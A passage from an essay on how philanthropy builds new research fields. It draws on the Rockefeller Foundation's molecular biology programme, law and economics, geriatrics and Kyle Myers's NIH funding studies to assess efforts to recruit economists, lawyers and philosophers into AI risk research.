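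Kohler finds "nothing novel" in Weaver's idea. Geneticists already expected their next major advance to be a chemical understanding of the gene, researchers on embryos and hormones were turning to chemistry, and Niels Bohr and other physicists were predicting a revolution in biology. Kohler still thinks it mattered that Weaver came from outside biology. A biologist might have tried to strengthen each established discipline, whereas Weaver thought of large problems that scientists could attack from any direction.

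The Depression, like Weaver's money, pushed physicists toward biology. Critics blamed rapid technical progress for the slump, and some proposed a moratorium on research. Some physical scientists turned to biology and psychology, hoping to restore their prestige and keep their research programmes alive. Counting the people who moved would therefore not separate the effect of the money from the effect of the Depression. The same problem arises with AI risk, where ChatGPT as well as funding may have drawn researchers in.

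The foundation knew that its money could produce false enthusiasm. In 1934 a committee led by the trustee Raymond Fosdick warned that when a foundation announces an interest in a subject, "there will be plenty of institutions that will develop a zeal" for it. Open Philanthropy had a similar worry in 2017, when it suspected researchers of relabelling old work as AI safety. Henry Dakin, a scientist Fosdick's committee consulted, thought the foundation should plan less and allow "more scientific opportunism".

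### Did the foundation create molecular biology?

Admirers credit the programme with establishing molecular biology. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* says the foundation rooted the field "almost singlehandedly". FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, claims that Weaver funded the field "into existence" and reports that he spent about 80% of his budget on it for about two decades. In 2026 it urged the OpenAI Foundation to copy him. By 1965, 15 of the 18 Nobel Prizes for molecular biology had gone to people the foundation had supported, on average about 20 years before they won.

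The Nobel figures show that Weaver was good at choosing scientists, but they are weaker evidence that his money helped them succeed. A foundation that backed the 100 most promising people in a small field would have funded most of its later prizewinners, even if they would all have done the same work without the money. The 20-year gap makes it unlikely that Weaver just backed people who were already famous, but the scientists he chose might still have succeeded with someone else's money.

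In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the view that the Rockefeller Foundation had been central to the development of molecular biology. García Deister (2011) describes her argument and the replies to it in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*. Abir-Am accepted that the foundation had paid to bring the tools of physics into biology, and that this had hastened the study of life at the molecular level. But she dated the discipline of molecular biology to the 1960s, by which time the war had tied university research much more closely to the aims of governments. The foundation had been one of the steadiest sources of money between 1930 and 1960, but she did not think this meant it had produced the discipline.

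Four historians wrote separate replies. Edward Yoxen argued that the foundation had selected problems and experimental methods as well as paying for techniques, and had tried to change what biologists would accept as an explanation. John Fuerst thought physics had defined the problems molecular biologists studied, as well as supplying tools for old ones. In a 1991 book, Kohler instead wrote that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping people who worked across disciplines. On Kohler's reading, Weaver's approach was closer to the Center for AI Safety's when it hired philosophers and gave them broad examples than to OpenAI's when it asked social scientists to test debate.

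García Deister also warns about hindsight. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod, of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, explained how a bacterium switches on its genes for digesting lactose, a sugar. A protein blocks the genes until lactose disables it. Historians often present this as the solution to one of the fundamental problems the Rockefeller Foundation had set out to solve decades earlier. García Deister objects to treating the problem as if someone had defined it in advance. Scientists often reformulate a problem while working on it, and the funder may then get credit for a question it never asked in that form. The same could easily happen with AI risk, because a funder that called for research on keeping AI "beneficial" will seem in retrospect to have anticipated almost anything its grantees did.

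Despite their dispute, Abir-Am accepted that the money sped up research, and Kohler accepted that the idea was old. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* reports that historians have repeatedly credited Weaver with a vital role in the field's early years, because he funded physicists, chemists and mathematicians willing to take up biological questions. Historians still cannot say how much later the discipline would have appeared without him, or what form it would have taken. The foundation's archives contain plenty of information about what it paid for, but much less about what its grantees would otherwise have done.

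### What Open Philanthropy learned about building fields

Open Philanthropy looked for precedents early in its work on AI. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) studied how other fields had grown and what donors had contributed. He chose cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and he thought the funder would most likely apply the lessons to AI first. The study came out two years before Open Philanthropy launched the Georgetown think tank.

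| Field | Main sources of money | What Muehlhauser thought explained its progress |
|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Foundations and a US government endowment | Doctors had neglected the subject |
| Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology | Philanthropists, on a small scale | Slow growth, perhaps because of doubtful claims and quarrels with neighbouring scientists |
| Neoliberalism | A few foundations, big business and the wealthy | Long investment in scholars, luck, and conclusions that suited rich backers |
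| The conservative legal movement | Foundations and companies | Donors who criticised their own strategy and changed it |
| American geriatrics | A few large funders, notably the John A. Hartford Foundation | Conventional methods on a large scale |
| American environmentalism | Many small donors, with early help from foundations | A surge of public concern |
| Animal advocacy | Many small donors | In its early days, a wider movement for humane reform |

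Muehlhauser concluded that people had already tried most of the "obvious" ways to build a field, and that these often worked. In an academic field, they are paying for workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and requests for proposals. Open Philanthropy later used many of these methods for AI risk.

He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but the other fields quickly. For example, he wanted to spend less than ten hours on the history of the conservative legal movement. He warned that his impressions of these fields were even more likely to be wrong than those of bioethics. He also found some of his candidates through an Open Philanthropy article called "Philanthropy's Success Stories" and an almanac of American philanthropy. His sample therefore probably contains too few foundations that paid for the same kinds of workshops and professorships without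 results, so it is better evidence that the usual methods can work than of how often they do.

Bioethics shows that a new field may need a subject that established professions have neglected, as well as money. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised moral questions that most American doctors did not want to spend time on. Philosophers and theologians took them up, with $10 million to $20 million from foundations and other early funders up to the end of the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Bioethicists had less influence in Europe, where hospitals had the same new treatments but medical societies had kept their authority over ethics. The American funders were lucky that doctors had left the subject to others, and AI safety's donors may have had similar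 luck in 2015, when most universities were avoiding AI safety.

### Economists in the law schools

The rise of "law and economics", the use of economic theory to analyse legal rules, is a particularly useful comparison because people and ideas moved between two of the disciplines that AI risk funders later recruited from. Muehlhauser relied mainly on a 2008 history by Steven Teles. A few scholars at the University of Chicago began the work in the 1940s and 1950s. One of them, Aaron Director, came there with foundation money that the economist Friedrich Hayek had arranged.

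Henry Manne did the most to spread law and economics. He ran seminars lasting several weeks to teach economics to law professors, and a separate programme for judges, which 40% of federal judges had attended by 1990. He also raised money for 33 economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of them found academic posts. The John M. Olin Foundation learned about the field from Manne and became its largest funder. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other law schools felt pressure to keep up. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989. That is more than $9 million at 2017 prices, or roughly a sixth of Open Philanthropy's first grant to Georgetown.

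Law and economics fits the feedback account well. Manne and his colleagues already had their research questions when they changed what the Olin Foundation paid for. The foundation then multiplied the number of people asking those questions.

The rest of the conservative legal movement did badly at first. Its early law firms each served a region and depended on local businessmen, who tended to drop their free-market principles when state intervention would help their companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised this approach in a report for the Scaife Foundation. Several foundations then moved money from the activities he had criticised to others, including the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers.

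Horowitz shared the donors' aims and told them how to pursue those aims more effectively, which donors can accept more easily than an argument that their aims are wrong. But the lawyers these donors supported also changed some of the movement's ideas. Over decades of debate, they gave up the doctrine that judges should show restraint and settled on the view that judges should follow the original meaning of the constitution's text. The lawyers and economists paid by AI safety's donors do not appear to have changed those donors' beliefs as much.

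American geriatrics fits the agenda-first account better. In the early 1980s the John A. Hartford Foundation saw that the country had too few specialists for the number of old people it would soon have. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million, an average of about $800,000 each. It also worked with grantees to add questions about older patients to medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject even without a grant.

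### The price of changing direction

Kyle Myers of Harvard Business School has estimated how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies. Most applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) propose their own topics, but the NIH also issues calls for research on narrow subjects, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, with $2 million to $3 million for each call. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) describes how he compared the money in each call, how similar the call was to a scientist's earlier work, and whether the scientist applied. If scientists pass up well-funded calls on unfamiliar subjects and answer smaller ones close to their earlier work, it must take a lot of money to get them to change subject.

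Moving scientists to different research turned out to be very costly. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated that scientists would need about $4 million in expected funding to accept a 30% change in their work, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. The grant itself would have to be larger if winning were uncertain, so a scientist with a one-in-eight chance would need a $32 million grant. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an estimate from an earlier draft that a fairly small change, of one standard deviation, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

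Scientists were more likely to apply to funding calls that were similar to their own work, and this similarity mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect on applying of being in the top 1% for similarity to a call was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

Changes of 30% are common in Myers's data, although hardly any scientists could have expected $4 million for making one. Many who changed that much probably had other reasons, such as curiosity or the end of a line of research. The $4 million is better understood as the price of moving a scientist who has no such reason.

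Myers also studied what happened to scientists who won funding. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but had different chances of funding because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Myers explains in an online appendix that specialist panels score the proposals, which then compete for money from separate institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute. A proposal can therefore have a lower chance than another with the same score because its institute has less to spend that year. The winners published more than the losers, and their work was closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

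Moving researchers into AI risk could cost more or less than moving them within medicine. Myers attributes the high cost largely to biomedical scientists' long and specialised training, and many of them also have laboratories to run. An economic theorist or a philosopher can change topic for less money. However, an academic who took up AI risk in 2015, unlike one who took up brain tumours, might have worried about looking foolish and wanted more money to compensate. Myers also measured movement within medical research, and moving to another discipline may cost more.

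Targeted calls may still be worth their high price. The 2018 draft found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal. The published version suggested that the extra costs of targeted research may be more than offset, because more productive scientists pursue the grants.

### Who would answer a call about AI risk?

Myers's results suggest that a call for research on AI risk would mostly attract people already close to the subject. Many of the recruits fit this prediction. Heather Roff, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for example, received grants for work similar to what they had already published.

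Most of the payments were also far below the $4 million it took to change a researcher's direction at the NIH. Michael Webb's grant of $76,318 was about 2% of that amount, and the Center for AI Safety offered its philosophers $60,000 each. Such sums can pay for the time of someone who is already interested, but they would rarely persuade an established professor to abandon a successful line of research. A younger researcher with less to give up might accept.

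AI companies come closest to paying Myers's price. A senior economist on the highest reported pay, $925,000 a year, would earn $4 million in a little over four years. Researchers should also find a salary more persuasive than a grant of the same size, because most of a grant goes on research costs. But the companies have mainly hired economists who had already turned to AI, so they may have paid enough to persuade people to change subject when their hires did not need to.

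The NIH evidence also suggests that many recruits will return to their old subjects within about five years of a grant. Weaver and the Olin Foundation kept paying for much longer. Jobs at Georgetown's think tank and LawAI depend on the new subject, so they should keep researchers working on it better than a single grant would. Professors on leave at AI companies can go back to their departments and their earlier questions. Myers knew of no grant whose only purpose was to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 programme, which offers scholars time to turn their research towards AI, is close to such a grant.

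Newcomers' first work can be valuable even when it is full of mistakes. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled in Teles's history that Richard Posner and others would study family law for six weeks and then write articles explaining that everyone in the field was wrong. Posner "never got things exactly right", Baird said, but he changed how people talked about law. In molecular biology, many key experiments failed or barely worked during the first five years of Weaver's programme, according to FreakTakes. Posner could apply an existing theory to legal rules that anyone could look up, while the physicists and chemists had to make their methods work on living things.

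AI risk has attracted both kinds of work. Gabriel Weil's liability proposal and the prize-winning essay on interest rates quickly applied existing tools to neglected problems. OpenAI's debate experiments were more like the early laboratory work, because under each new set of rules the researchers found another way for a dishonest debater to win. A funder that compared the two kinds of work after a couple of years would probably prefer the economists and lawyers, and might give up on the experimenters too soon.
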